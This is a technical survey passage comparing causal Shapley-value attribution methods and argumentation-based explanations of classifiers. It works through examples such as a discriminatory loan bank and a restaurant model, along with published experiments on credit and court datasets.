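Let *X*₁ be a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let *X*₂ be a copy of it. The predictor outputs *X*₂ and ignores *X*₁. For the input (1, 1) the output is 1, and the average output is 0.5, so the two scores must share the remaining 0.5. With two features, the Shapley formula for *X*₁ reduces to

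$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

Everyone agrees that *v*(∅) = 0.5 and that *v*({2}) = *v*({1, 2}) = 1. The only disputed term is *v*({1}), the average output when *X*₁ is 1 and *X*₂ is not fixed.

If interventions act on the predictor's inputs only, *X*₂ keeps its ordinary distribution. Then *v*({1}) = 0.5, and the scores are 0 and 0.5.

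In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) use the causal graph of the features to determine how setting one feature changes the others. If *X*₁ causes *X*₂, setting the coin to heads also sets the copy to heads, so *v*({1}) = 1 and the scores are 0.25 and 0.25. If *X*₂ causes *X*₁, setting *X*₁ does not change *X*₂, and the scores are again 0 and 0.5.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, instead average only over the feature orderings in which known causes come before their effects, whereas Shapley's formula averages over all orderings. With *X*₁ first, it is credited with the whole rise from 0.5 to 1. *X*₂ adds nothing after that, so *X*₁ scores 0.5 and *X*₂ scores 0.

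| Scores for *X*₁ and *X*₂ | *X*₁ causes *X*₂ | *X*₂ causes *X*₁ | A hidden factor causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions on inputs only | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values, causes first | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The last entry in the table looks like a mistake in the asymmetric method, because *X*₁ gets half the credit even though setting it has no effect on *X*₂ when a hidden factor drives both. *X*₁ gets this credit because Frye and colleagues fill in missing features from cases that match the known ones, which means they observe the known features instead of setting them. Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* shows in a similar table that the same three splits appear for any linear predictor that uses only *X*₂.

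To illustrate what each pair of scores is useful for, suppose *X*₁ is having a job, *X*₂ is having a high income, and the lender's predictor uses only income.

- The scores 0 and 0.5 tell the applicant which entries on the form affect the output. Changing the job entry alone does nothing.
- The scores 0.25 and 0.25 estimate how far the prediction would move if someone changed each feature in the applicant's life, including any effects on other features. The method averages over which change comes first, so job and income share the credit.
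- The scores 0.5 and 0 trace the prediction to its root cause. They give the shift from learning that she has a job, and then what her income adds for someone who already knows about the job.

Frye and colleagues also describe the opposite ordering, with effects before causes, for people who want the immediate cause. That ordering gives scores of 0 and 0.5 here.

### Inputs to a program or features of a person

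Janzing and colleagues distinguish a program's inputs from a person's true features, and argue that only scores based on the inputs alone explain the predictor. They tested this on linear predictors, defining a feature's correct score as its weight times its distance from the average. They ran 1,000 trials each on simulated data with 3 features, simulated data with 10 features, and random sets of features from a smartphone activity dataset. The inputs-only scores were much closer to the correct ones than scores that fill in missing features from matching cases. But this definition of a correct score counts only direct effects, so the experiment shows that the software measures direct effects well and could not have supported counting indirect effects too.

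Heskes and colleagues want scores to count root causes, such as genetic markers, that act through other features. Inputs-only scores ignore these causes, so they deliberately drop the separation between features and inputs. Their main example is a model that predicts daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. It predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012, when the temperature was 13 degrees, and 6,241 for 3 December, when it was 13.27 degrees. Inputs-only scores explain both predictions in nearly the same way, by temperature. Causal Shapley values also attribute part of each prediction to the season, so the two explanations differ because 13 degrees is cool for October but warm for December. The asymmetric scores put almost all the emphasis on the season.

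Heskes and colleagues defend their version with norm theory, a psychological account in which people explain an event by contrasting it with what is normal in its context. This defence is plausible and fits Miller's point about foils. But they ran no user study, and they leave it to future studies to test whether the scores suit the people who need them.

The dispute between inputs-only scores and scores computed with a causal graph seems to be mostly about which question to answer. Someone checking for discrimination may need both. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. To compute asymmetric Shapley values, they put age, sex, native country and race before the other features in the causal order. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, accounting for roughly 3% of the network's accuracy.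 Sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, which the network also uses. If a predictor used those features but not sex, the inputs-only score for sex would be exactly zero.

Counting indirect effects has its own drawback, because the scores then mix facts about the predictor with facts about the world. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test, and the predictor estimates the probability of diabetes from blood glucose and carbohydrate intake. Both diabetes and breakfast raise glucose. By their formula, a glucose value of 130 means a 97% probability of diabetes after a carbohydrate intake of 30, but only 23% after an intake of 60, because the larger breakfast accounts for more of the glucose. Ordinary and causal Shapley values therefore both give carbohydrates a negative score.

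This score describes the predictor correctly, since the predictor does lower its estimate when the breakfast is larger, but a patient might read it as advice to eat more carbohydrates. Martin and Haufe avoid this by intervening on the other features while only observing the one they are scoring, which gives carbohydrates a score of zero. They say explicitly that they want to explain the process behind the data, not a particular trained model. A score of zero would be wrong for someone auditing the model, because the model's estimate does depend on carbohydrates.

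A predictor can use effects to infer causes even when its attribution scores are computed with a causal graph. Urbaniak and colleagues describe a chain in which *X* causes *M* and *M* causes *Y*, with a predictor that estimates *M* from *X* and *Y*. Scores computed with interventions still give *Y* 0.125 of the 0.5 shared between *X* and *Y*, although *Y* has no effect on *M*. Scores based on matching cases give *Y* about 0.19.

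A further weakness of the asymmetric method is that adding an arrow with zero strength can change its scores. Heskes and colleagues demonstrate this with a predictor that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature scores 0.25. Adding a zero-strength arrow from *X*₁ to *X*₂ changes the scores to 0 for *X*₁ and 0.5 for *X*₂, although the data and the predictor stay the same. An analyst who adds a doubtful arrow as a precaution can therefore change the whole explanation.

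### Moving the credit from features to links

All these methods assign scores to features. Heskes and colleagues can split a causal Shapley value into a direct and an indirect part, but the indirect part doesn't show which other features the effect passed through. In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) instead score each link in the graph. They object that asymmetric scores hide direct effects, and that causal Shapley values make a feature share its credit with the features upstream of it.

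Their method compares the input with a background case and treats each link as a channel that carries a value from one variable to the next. At the start, every variable receives the background values. The algorithm then follows one path at a time from a source to the output, passing the actual values along it. It credits any change in the output to every link on that path. The algorithm repeats this for every order in which it could take the branches and averages the results.

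Suppose that a predictor gives 10 points for having a job and 30 points for a high income, and that the applicant's income is high only because of her job. Compared with an unemployed applicant on a low income, her links score as follows:

- job → prediction: 10
- job → income: 30
- income → prediction: 30

The total is 40 wherever one cuts the graph between the sources and the output. A cut just before the prediction crosses an edge from job carrying 10 and an edge from income carrying 30. These are the ordinary SHAP values. A cut just after job crosses edges carrying the same amounts, but both start at job, so job gets all 40, as in the asymmetric method. Wang and colleagues call such a cut an explanation boundary. In their view, the older methods disagreed because each implicitly used a different boundary.

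In the coin example, the links *X*₁ → *X*₂ and *X*₂ → output each get a score of 0.5. A reader can see from these links that the output depends directly on *X*₂ and that *X*₂ got its value from *X*₁. None of the three pairs of scores can show this.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on linear predictors, using random graphs of ten variables and a health survey of 9,932 people. Its average error was 0.0 for both direct and indirect effects. Ordinary SHAP also had no error on direct effects, but its errors on indirect effects were 0.8 on the survey and 1.1 on the random graphs. The asymmetric method had errors of 1.5 and 1.2 on direct effects. They describe the test as a sanity check, and it is only that, because the method was given the full graph and every relation was linear.

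A non-linear survival model better illustrates what the graph is for. For a 40-year-old compared with a 35-year-old, ordinary SHAP gave age a score of 0.10 towards earlier death, and the asymmetric method gave it 0.16. The version of SHAP that uses matching cases gave −0.26, as if being older were protective. This happened because the person's magnesium level is typical of people older than 40, so once the method had accounted for magnesium, learning that the person was only 40 lowered the predicted risk. Shapley Flow shows age acting partly through blood pressure. But Wang and colleagues drew this graph themselves from what they call a limited understanding of the causal relations, and say it oversimplifies them.

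### Newer variants and learned graphs

Shapley Flow needs a complete causal graph, which few analysts have. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates one from the data. The PC algorithm uses tests of statistical independence to find a graph, or a set of possible graphs, and the IDA algorithm estimates the strength of each link. The method then computes Shapley values with interventions on that graph, multiplies each by the feature's share of the total causal strength, and rescales them so they again add up to the prediction.

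In one simulation, smoking and stress both raise the risk of lung cancer and both make people drink more coffee, but coffee has no effect on cancer. For the case they report, the scores were:

| Feature | Kernel SHAP | Causal SHAP | SHAP after retraining without coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 3.24 | 5.35 | 5.22 |
| Stress | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Coffee | 1.95 | 0.00 | – |

Ng and colleagues use the last column as the correct answer, and Causal SHAP comes very close to it. (Their column of "root mean squared errors", 0.0167 against 3.9193, actually gives sums of squares for these two methods. The true figures are about 0.09 and 1.40.)

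However, the last column describes a different predictor. Kernel SHAP is the standard approximation of inputs-only scores, and its score of 1.95 for coffee suggests that the original predictor did use coffee. Causal SHAP gives a score of zero to any feature that has no causal path to the target, even if the predictor uses it. The rescaling then moves coffee's share to the other features, nearly all of it to smoking. This is a reasonable way to learn about lung cancer, but it would hide the kind of fault that an auditor looks for. The score of 1.95 is more descriptively accurate than the score of 0.

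On real medical data, the method had almost no advantage. Ng and colleagues fed features to a predictor from most to least important, as ranked by each method. They used the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to measure how well the predictor separated patients from healthy people.

| Method | Irritable bowel syndrome | Colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal SHAP | 0.859 ± 0.023 | 0.627 ± 0.019 |
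| Kernel SHAP | 0.855 ± 0.028 | 0.626 ± 0.015 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.827 ± 0.036 | 0.587 ± 0.026 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0.823 ± 0.036 | 0.618 ± 0.017 |

The differences between Causal SHAP and Kernel SHAP are far smaller than the variation between the five runs. The other two causal methods used graphs from the same algorithms and did worse than Kernel SHAP. The test may put them at a disadvantage, since it measures how well the selected features help the predictor, and a feature can help without causing anything. It also can't show whether a poor result comes from the method or the graph, and the PC algorithm assumes that no hidden variables affect the data.

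Martin and Haufe also tried learned graphs, in 3,000 simulated systems with eight features each. Where one feature was almost purely a common effect, like glucose in the breakfast example, ordinary regression weights shifted misleadingly when that feature was included, while Martin and Haufe's weights remained stable. However, all the systems were linear with non-Gaussian noise, the setting their discovery algorithm was designed for.

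Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the graph as given in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. They score links as Shapley Flow does, then add up the scores of the links leaving each feature to get one score per feature. They argue that the sum of Shapley Flow's feature totals is too large. In the coin example, the totals are 0.5 and 0.5, when there is only 0.5 to share. Their method, DAG-SHAP, gives 0.5 and 0. They also say that Shapley Flow ignores variation that arises in a feature itself rather than in its causes, although Wang and colleagues handle this by giving each feature its own noise variable as an extra source.

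Sun and colleagues' worked example is less convincing than it looks because it mixes two reference points. *X*₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, *X*₂ is *X*₁ plus another variable uniform between 0 and 1, and the output is the larger of *X*₁ and *X*₂. For the input (1, 2), causal Shapley values are 3/4 and 5/4, while DAG-SHAP gives 3/2 and 1/2, which Sun and colleagues prefer because *X*₁ also influences *X*₂. But they start from an output of zero and then, once *X*₁ is fixed, set the variable added to it to its average, 1/2. This credits *X*₁ with an extra 1/2 that it did not produce. DAG-SHAP gives 1 and 1 if zero is the reference throughout, and 1/2 and 1/2 if averages are used throughout.

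In the paper's experiments, DAG-SHAP had the lowest error on all three datasets. With a neural network on simulated data, its error was 6.84, against 19.80 for ordinary SHAP, 58.75 for causal Shapley values and 78.92 for asymmetric Shapley values. The benchmark scores came from splitting each feature into copies with one outgoing link each and scoring the copies, which is close to what DAG-SHAP does. The errors therefore mostly measure how far the other methods are from DAG-SHAP's definition of a correct score. Surprisingly, ordinary SHAP, which uses no graph, still came closer to that definition than causal and asymmetric Shapley values, which do use one.

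*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) addresses the problem of large graphs, attributing outputs along causal paths in random graphs of 100 to 1,000 features. Its main benchmark uses the true equations of each graph, so it doesn't show how reliable the scores would be with estimated equations. An analyst who is unsure of the graph can at least try several. Bucur mentions an applied COVID-19 study that considered three plausible partial graphs.

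### What a number on a link leaves out

The Old Boys' Club Bank shows how far link scores can go. The bank refused Alice because she is a woman and never looked at her credit, which was bad. Applying Shapley Flow to the bank's two equations, with a man with good credit as the background case, gives these scores:

| Link | Score |
|---|---|
| gender → loan | −0.75 |
| gender → failed check | +0.25 |
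| credit → failed check | −0.50 |
| failed check → loan | −0.25 |

The link scores improve on SHAP because they differ between two banks that no method using only inputs and outputs can distinguish. For the second bank, which checks credit first, the roles of gender and credit swap. Adding up the scores of the links that leave each feature gives the even split again, −0.5 for gender and −0.5 for credit.

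But the scores still assign half the blame for the refusal to bad credit, which played no part in it. In half of the orders, the algorithm sets the credit to bad before it changes the gender from male to female, so the bank checks the credit of a hypothetical man, who fails. The +0.25 arises in a similar way, when changing the gender to female removes the effect of a failed check that never happened to Alice. Each score is an average over such hypothetical sequences. None of them shows that being a woman made Alice's credit irrelevant, which is the fact that matters most to her.

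An argumentation framework can express it with a single attack. "The bank does not check women's credit" attacks "her bad credit would fail the check", and since nothing attacks the first argument, the second is rejected. Scores only add up, with no equivalent rule for one consideration defeating another. The procedure that Urbaniak and colleagues take from the theory of actual causality also assigns no blame to her credit, and it uses only the equations. An argument graph gets this right only if a person or an algorithm puts the attack in the right place.

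One could also reply that signed link scores already contain most of what an argument graph shows. A positive link is a support, a negative link is an attack, the size of the score is the strength, and the path gives the route. This seems right for the applicant with the job, whose three links are all supports. None of them defeats another, so redrawing them as arguments would add only wording. A redrawn graph that kept only the plus signs would even lose information, because the scores also show that she would have 30 points fewer without the higher income.

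This works because her points are added together. If Alice removed the −0.50 for her credit, she would expect to be halfway to a loan, and the bank would still refuse her.

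## Support and attack read off a causal model's equations

An argument graph can explain Alice's refusal only if its supports and attacks are in the right places. *Forging Argumentative Explanations from Causal Models* (Rago, Russo and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for calculating where they go from a causal model and one input. The method tests every link between a variable and one of its parents, and labels the link as a support, an attack or neither. Nobody has to judge individual links, but the causal model still has to be supplied.

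### From equations to arrows

The method starts by drawing an influence graph, with an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation uses it. The graph shows which variables affect which others, but not whether an effect is helpful or harmful, or whether it made a difference for the given input.

An explanation mould adds this information. It is a list of yes-or-no tests, one for each kind of arrow the explanation may contain. For the input being explained, the method applies the tests to every link in the influence graph and drops any link that fails them all. A mould with a single test might give a graph of supports only, while a mould with one test for support and another for attack gives a bipolar argumentation framework. The analyst chooses the mould, ideally to suit the explanation's readers.

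The mould that Rago and colleagues develop furthest reverses a standard idea in argumentation theory. Researchers in that field usually start with a graph whose arrows are already labelled, then check whether a rule for calculating the arguments' strengths gives sensible results. One property they check for is bi-variate reinforcement, which Amgoud and Ben-Naim formulated in 2018. Under this property, strengthening an attacker must not strengthen its target, and strengthening a supporter must not weaken its target.

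A causal model's equations already give every variable a value, which can serve as its strength, but the arrows aren't labelled as supports or attacks. The method therefore looks for links that meet reinforcement's conditions for a support or an attack, and labels them accordingly. The result is called a reinforcement explanation.

Suppose *W*₁ is a parent of *W*₂. For the input in question, *W*₁ supports *W*₂ if:

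1. no higher value of *W*₁ would lower *W*₂,
2. no lower value of *W*₁ would raise *W*₂, and
3. at least one of these changes would move *W*₂.

*W*₁ attacks *W*₂ if:

1. no higher value of *W*₁ would raise *W*₂,
2. no lower value of *W*₁ would lower *W*₂, and
3. at least one of these changes would move *W*₂.

In symbols, if $f_{W_2}[u]$ is the value of *W*₂ for input *u*, a support requires

$$f_{W_2}[u, do(W_1 = w^+)] \;\ge\; f_{W_2}[u] \;\ge\; f_{W_2}[u, do(W_1 = w^-)]$$

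for every value $w^+$ above the current one and every value $w^-$ below it, with at least one of the inequalities strict. Without the third condition, a parent that has no effect would count as both a supporter and an attacker.

DARX, a related but stricter method, requires every alternative value to shift the probability in the same direction. That rule excluded the 35-year-old loan applicant's age, because younger applicants were less likely to repay and older ones more likely. Here her age supports repayment, because the probability only rises with age.

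### The restaurant example

Rago and colleagues illustrate the method with a group of people deciding whether to enter a restaurant. The model has four true-or-false variables:

- *U*₁: the menu spells "margherita" correctly, and not like the drink.
- *U*₂: there is pineapple on the pizzas.
- *V*₁: the pizzeria seems to be legitimately Italian.
- *V*₂: the group goes in.

The equations are *V*₁ = *U*₁ AND NOT *U*₂, and *V*₂ = *V*₁. The next table shows the method's results for each possible input, alongside the SHAP values for *V*₁ under a background distribution in which all four inputs are equally likely. In every row, *V*₁ also supports *V*₂.

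| *U*₁, *U*₂ | *V*₁ | Arrows into *V*₁ | SHAP value of *U*₁ | SHAP value of *U*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | *U*₁ supports, *U*₂ attacks | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | *U*₂ attacks | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | none | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | *U*₁ supports | −0.375 | +0.125 |

A SHAP value's sign describes the effect of a variable's current value, while an arrow's label describes the effect of increasing the variable. In the first row, SHAP therefore counts the absence of pineapple in favour of the restaurant, and the graph has an attack from pineapple because adding it would count against the restaurant. The two explanations are consistent.

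When the menu is spelled correctly but there is pineapple (1, 1), the method correctly leaves out the spelling, because the pineapple determines the result whether or not there is a spelling mistake. SHAP still gives the spelling +0.125. When neither feature is fixed yet, learning that the spelling is correct raises the average of *V*₁ from 0.25 to 0.5, and SHAP gives this step a weight of one half. Devaluation received the same kind of credit in the financial example.

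The method does much worse when the spelling is wrong and there is pineapple too (0, 1). Either fault is enough to put the group off, so correcting only one changes nothing, and both links fail the third condition. The graph shows that the group stayed outside because the place didn't seem Italian, but not why it didn't seem Italian. SHAP gives both faults as reasons, with equal weight, as most people would.

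A missing arrow can therefore mean either that a variable was irrelevant, like the spelling in the second row, or that it was one of two sufficient reasons, like the spelling in the third. A reader who sees only the graph cannot tell which. In 2022, Rago and colleagues acknowledged that these explanations are not meant for cases where several variables must change together. This limit comes from the test, not from causal models as such, since some definitions of cause count both faults as causes.

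The same causal model can also give different explanations under different moulds. The 2021 paper also tries a mould with supports only, in which a link counts as a support if both its ends have the same value and switching the first would switch the second. For the input with correct spelling and no pineapple, this mould gives a chain from the spelling to "seems Italian" to going in. It leaves out the absence of pineapple, although that was just as necessary.

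### What the proofs guarantee

Rago and colleagues proved in 2022 that reinforcement explanations have several desirable properties. Four of them hold whenever the variables have ordered values:

- Uniqueness: the same model, input and choice of variables to display always give the same graph.
- Acyclicity: the arrows never form a loop, so no argument ends up supporting or attacking itself.
- Unambiguity: no link is both a support and an attack.
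- Relevance: every arrow in the explanation is also a link in the causal model.

Most of these properties follow almost directly from the definitions, and some are more useful to a user than others. Uniqueness guarantees a single explanation for each decision, but so does SHAP when it is computed exactly with a fixed background. Relevance is more useful. An attribution chart for *V*₂ would connect pineapple directly to the group's decision, which would puzzle anyone who doesn't share the group's views on pizza. The graph has to go through "seems to be legitimately Italian", which makes the reason clear. That benefit comes from the causal model, and a plain diagram of the model would provide it too.

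Three more properties hold only if every variable is true or false. The most useful is bipolar counterfactuality, which means that switching the variable at the start of any arrow switches the one at its end, so a reader can rely on each arrow to predict the effect of a change. A support also always joins two variables with the same value, and an attack always joins two with different values. The true variables therefore form a coherent set. None of them attacks another, either directly or through a chain of supports ending in an attack, and if one of them supports a variable, no other attacks it. This is close to what Dung's theory requires of a set of acceptable arguments, so people can reason about the graph as they would about a debate.

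These guarantees cover single arrows, and readers will naturally follow paths. Suppose that a man with bad credit applies to the Old Boys' Club Bank. He fails the credit check and the bank refuses him. The method gives three arrows:

- being a man supports "failed check", because the bank would not have checked a woman,
- bad credit supports "failed check", and
- "failed check" attacks "loan".

Each arrow is correct and passes the counterfactual test. But the path from gender through the failed check to the loan wrongly suggests that he was refused for being a man, when the bank would also have refused a woman with his credit. Gender affects the loan both directly and through the check, but the direct route gets no arrow here because switching his gender leaves the decision unchanged. The financial classifier's path from housing had a similar problem, for a different reason.

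Alice's own graph has no arrow into "loan", as is also the case under the published formula for DARX. When her gender changes, the definition recalculates "failed check" instead of holding it at its actual value. So the method as defined does not produce the support that would explain her refusal, which runs from being a man to getting the loan.

### When the causal model is the classifier

The method needs a causal model of a machine-learning classifier to explain it. For naive Bayes classifiers and neural networks, Rago and colleagues use the simplest possible model. The input features are the outside variables, the class is the only inside variable, and the equation for the class is the calculation the classifier uses to get a probability. Every feature directly affects the class, and no feature affects another.

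This "causal model" is just the predictor's input–output function. Intervening on it means changing one input and running the predictor again. The resulting arrows accurately describe causes within the predictor, but they don't show how the features affect each other in the world.

Flattening also removes the intermediate steps, so the method loses the advantage over SHAP that it had in the restaurant example. If an analyst flattens the Old Boys' Club Bank in this way, its rule becomes "approve men who do not have bad credit". This rule has the form *V*₁ = *U*₁ AND NOT *U*₂, and Alice's case matches that of the restaurant with both faults. Her explanation is therefore empty, whichever of the two banks refused her, whereas SHAP gives two reasons.

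Rago and colleagues explicitly treat the classifier as a black box and leave influences among features and intermediate variables to future work. The flattened version can still be used to advise an applicant, who can make an unwelcome classification less likely by raising its attackers and lowering its supporters. SHAP values don't show which way to change a feature. A negative score for income means that the applicant's income counts against her compared with the background, and she has to guess that more of it would help.

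### A comparison with SHAP on credit and court data

Rago, Russo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining classifiers' outputs with causal models and argumentation*, compared reinforcement explanations with SHAP on two datasets. FICO contains 10,458 credit records with 23 numerical features, each of which they divided into at most ten bands. COMPAS contains 6,950 records of criminal defendants with 12 features. The values of six of these features have no natural order, so they assigned a random one, which the method requires. They trained a naive Bayes classifier and a small neural network on three quarters of each dataset, and all four classifiers labelled about 71% of the remaining records correctly. They built the networks with CASTLE, a technique that learns a causal graph of the features to improve training, but they did not use that graph in the explanations.

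The first comparison counted how many features received an arrow, how many received a positive or negative SHAP value, and how often the two methods agreed. The published figures give opposite signs as a share of all disagreements, which the last row of the table below converts to a share of all features.

| | FICO, network | FICO, naive Bayes | COMPAS, network | COMPAS, naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
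| Support or attack | 87.3% | 28.3% | 77.3% | 64.2% |
| Positive or negative SHAP value | 76.4% | 88.2% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Methods agree | 39.8% | 30.2% | 16.0% | 7.2% |
| Methods give opposite signs | 31.8% | 7.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% |

Much of the disagreement probably arises in the same way as in the pineapple example in the first row of the restaurant table. Suppose that more income always makes approval likelier. Income is then a supporter for every applicant, but its SHAP value will tend to be negative for people who earn less than the background average. If half the applicants do, the signs will differ about half the time without either method being wrong. In the FICO network, the signs differed in nearly half of the cases where both methods reported one. Rago and colleagues similarly remark that explanations which look alike can mean quite different things, and that conveying the right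 meaning to users is a crucial and difficult problem.

A second experiment compared how well the methods find changes that reverse a prediction. The researchers took the one to five most important features according to each method, moved each feature one or more bands from its current value, and counted how often the classifier's decision changed.

This required a ranking, and supports and attacks have no sizes. Rago and colleagues therefore defined a new importance score for each feature:

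$$\omega = \sum_{u'} \frac{|f(u') - f(u)|}{\text{number of bands between } u \text{ and } u'}$$

Here *u* is the feature's current value and *f* is the classifier's probability. The sum includes a value *u′* only if it lies in the direction the arrow indicates and moves the probability across the decision threshold. For example, suppose a lender approves applicants above 0.50 and one applicant is at 0.40. Raising her income by one band gives 0.48, by two bands 0.56, and by three bands 0.62. The first move adds nothing because it doesn't reach the threshold. The other two contribute 0.16/2 and 0.22/3, so her income scores about 0.15. A feature that could raise her to 0.52 in a single step, and no further, would score 0.12.

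With the FICO network, reinforcement explanations led to more reversed decisions than SHAP in every setting. Changing more features also produced more reversals with reinforcement explanations, but not with SHAP. With naive Bayes on the same data, reinforcement explanations did better than SHAP when features moved by only one band, but the results for larger moves were mixed. On COMPAS, they did worse than SHAP in most settings.

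Rago and colleagues plausibly attribute the COMPAS result to the random orderings. Suppose a feature has five unordered categories that all have different effects, and a person is in the category with the middle effect. The feature gets an arrow only if the random order places the two weaker categories on one side of that person's category and the two stronger ones on the other, which has a 1 in 15 chance. A feature with two categories always gets an arrow if it matters, but the order determines whether the arrow is a support or an attack. The uniqueness theorem therefore holds only for a fixed order.

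The success on FICO is weaker evidence than it seems, because the importance score is calculated by trying out changes and recording which ones reverse the decision, and the experiment then counts reversals. SHAP values measure the average effect of knowing a feature, and Lundberg and Lee did not design them for this task. A comparison with a plain search for changes that reverse the decision, with no arrows, would have been more informative.

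The test of SHAP may also have changed features in the wrong direction. Rago and colleagues write that they did the same for SHAP as for their own method. If this means that they treated a positive SHAP value as a supporter and a negative one as an attacker, they would have moved many features the wrong way, because the signs often clashed in the FICO network. That would also explain why changing more features did not help SHAP.

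The article claims advantages over "a popular approach from the literature" in its abstract, but its conclusion limits the claim to cases that meet the method's conditions. In *Advancing the Boundaries of Formal Argumentation*, their introduction to the journal issue, D'Agostino, D'Asaro and Larese (2023) describe the results as promising and preliminary. Even that may overstate what the results show about causality and argumentation. The models contained no causal relations among features, so no feature supported or attacked another, and no user saw a graph. The advantage on the FICO data most likely came from searching directly for changes that work.

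### Correct explanations that leave things out

Potyka, Yin and Toni's *On the Tradeoff Between Correctness and Completeness in Argumentative Explainable AI* raises a more basic objection to reinforcement explanations, which Toni had worked on from the start. In the paper, an explanation is correct if every effect it shows is real, and complete if it shows every real effect. Reinforcement guarantees only correctness. A graph with no arrows satisfies it, because there is no arrow that could violate it.

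They give two reasons why a graph with one argument per feature will miss real effects. One is that features can work jointly. Their extreme case is the XOR function, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Whether the first input raises or lowers the output depends entirely on the second, so neither input has a consistent direction of effect and the graph stays empty. In a milder case, an applicant's degree might matter to a lender if her income is low, as with a recent graduate, but not if it is high.

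The XOR example applies to a graph that must hold for every combination of inputs, which Potyka and colleagues analyse. It doesn't affect reinforcement explanations, which cover one combination at a time. If the inputs are 1 and 0, the output is 1, and switching either input turns it to 0. The first input is therefore a supporter and the second an attacker, so the explanation leaves neither out. A rule that requires two conditions is harder for a local method when both fail, as with the restaurant with both faults and Alice's loan. Such rules are surely more common in lending than XOR.

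Their other reason applies to local explanations as well. A feature can push the output up in one range and down in another. Potyka and colleagues use an anomaly detector with a single feature *x* and the output

$$C(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x^2}}$$

which flags a case when the output is at least 0.7, or when *x* is more than about 0.92 away from zero. Take a case with *x* = 1, where the output is 0.73. Raising *x* to 2 increases the output to 0.98. Lowering *x* to 0 decreases it to 0.50, but lowering it further to −2 brings it back up to 0.98. The feature is neither a supporter nor an attacker, so the explanation is empty, although *x* is the only thing the detector looks at. SHAP would give *x* the whole difference between 0.73 and the average output. Potyka and colleagues mention body weight and blood pressure, where both high and low values are warning signs, and map coordinates in predictions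 of demand for property, where popular and unpopular areas alternate.

The FICO results suggest how much this matters in practice. For the naive Bayes classifier, only 28.3% of the 23 features (between six and seven) received an arrow, while SHAP gave a sign to about 20. In a naive Bayes classifier, changing one feature shifts the log odds of the class by an amount that doesn't depend on the other features, so joint effects can't explain the missing arrows. They must come almost entirely from features whose effect goes up and down from one band to the next. Some of these reversals may be real and others may be noise from bands with few records, but a single one can be enough to remove an arrow. Rago and colleagues reply that having more arrows isn't better in itself, since an explanation should contain only the relationships that the classifier has found. This is fair, but an effect that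 goes up and down is also a relationship that the classifier has found.

Potyka and colleagues suggest several remedies, all of which make the graph richer:

- An argument can stand for several features together, such as "misspelt menu and pineapple". Changing both would change the restaurant's status, so this argument would get the arrow that neither feature gets alone.
- Several arguments can share one arrow, so that they attack or support jointly.
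- An argument can stand for a range of values instead of a whole feature. The anomaly detector would have one argument for values below zero and another for values above it.

Each has a drawback. The 23 FICO features form 253 pairs and more than eight million larger groups, and somebody would have to decide which to show. An effect is more likely to have one direction within a narrow range, but narrow ranges produce more arguments. Wide ranges may hide or misstate effects. The points where an effect changes direction are hard to find in a large neural network. They are easier to find in an ensemble of decision trees, because the trees contain the cut-off points explicitly.

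Many standard layered neural networks correspond exactly to a bipolar argumentation framework with gradual strengths, so an argumentation graph can capture everything such a network does. But that graph is as hard to understand as the network, and Potyka and colleagues consider it an open question whether compressing it would preserve its accuracy.

They conjecture that the simple graph, with one argument per feature, can be both correct and complete only if the classifier is strongly monotonic or close to it. In a strongly monotonic classifier, each feature always pushes the output in one direction, whatever its current value and the values of the other features. They leave the conjecture unproven because a proof would need a more precise definition of completeness. A logistic regression on numerical features meets the condition if no coefficient is zero, and the signs of its coefficients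 would give a reader the same information as the graph's arrows.

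## Causal models translated into argumentation frameworks

Reinforcement explanations drop every link that fails their tests, which is why Alice got no reason for her refusal. Other researchers translate a whole causal model into an argumentation framework that gives the same answers, so the explanation can't contradict the model, although it may still be hard to read.

### Arguments from equations and assumptions

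In *Argumentation-based Causal and Counterfactual Reasoning*, Bengel, Blümel and colleagues (2022) start from a causal model in which every variable is true or false. They treat the model's equations as facts and make assumptions about the outside variables, which nobody can observe directly. The analyst can assume that an outside variable is true or that it is false, or include both assumptions to express uncertainty. An assumption stands unless something contradicts it.

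Their example is a patient who may have covid or flu:

- covid = coronavirus
- flu = influenza virus
- fever = covid OR flu
- chills = fever
- short of breath = covid AND at risk

The outside variables are the two viruses and "at risk", which is true if covid would make this patient short of breath. The analyst assumes that neither virus is present, but allows both true and false as assumptions for "at risk", because nobody knows which is correct.

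An argument's premises are a minimal set of assumptions that prove its conclusion when combined with the equations and the observations. One argument attacks another if its conclusion negates one of the other's premises.

Suppose a doctor observes a fever and wants to know whether the patient will be short of breath. Five arguments bear on the question:

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Attacks |
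|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | at risk, no influenza virus | short of breath | none |
| *a*₂ | not at risk | not at risk | *a*₁, *a*₃ |
| *a*₃ | at risk | at risk | *a*₂ |
| *a*₄ | no coronavirus | influenza virus | *a*₁, *a*₅ |
| *a*₅ | no influenza virus | coronavirus | *a*₄ |

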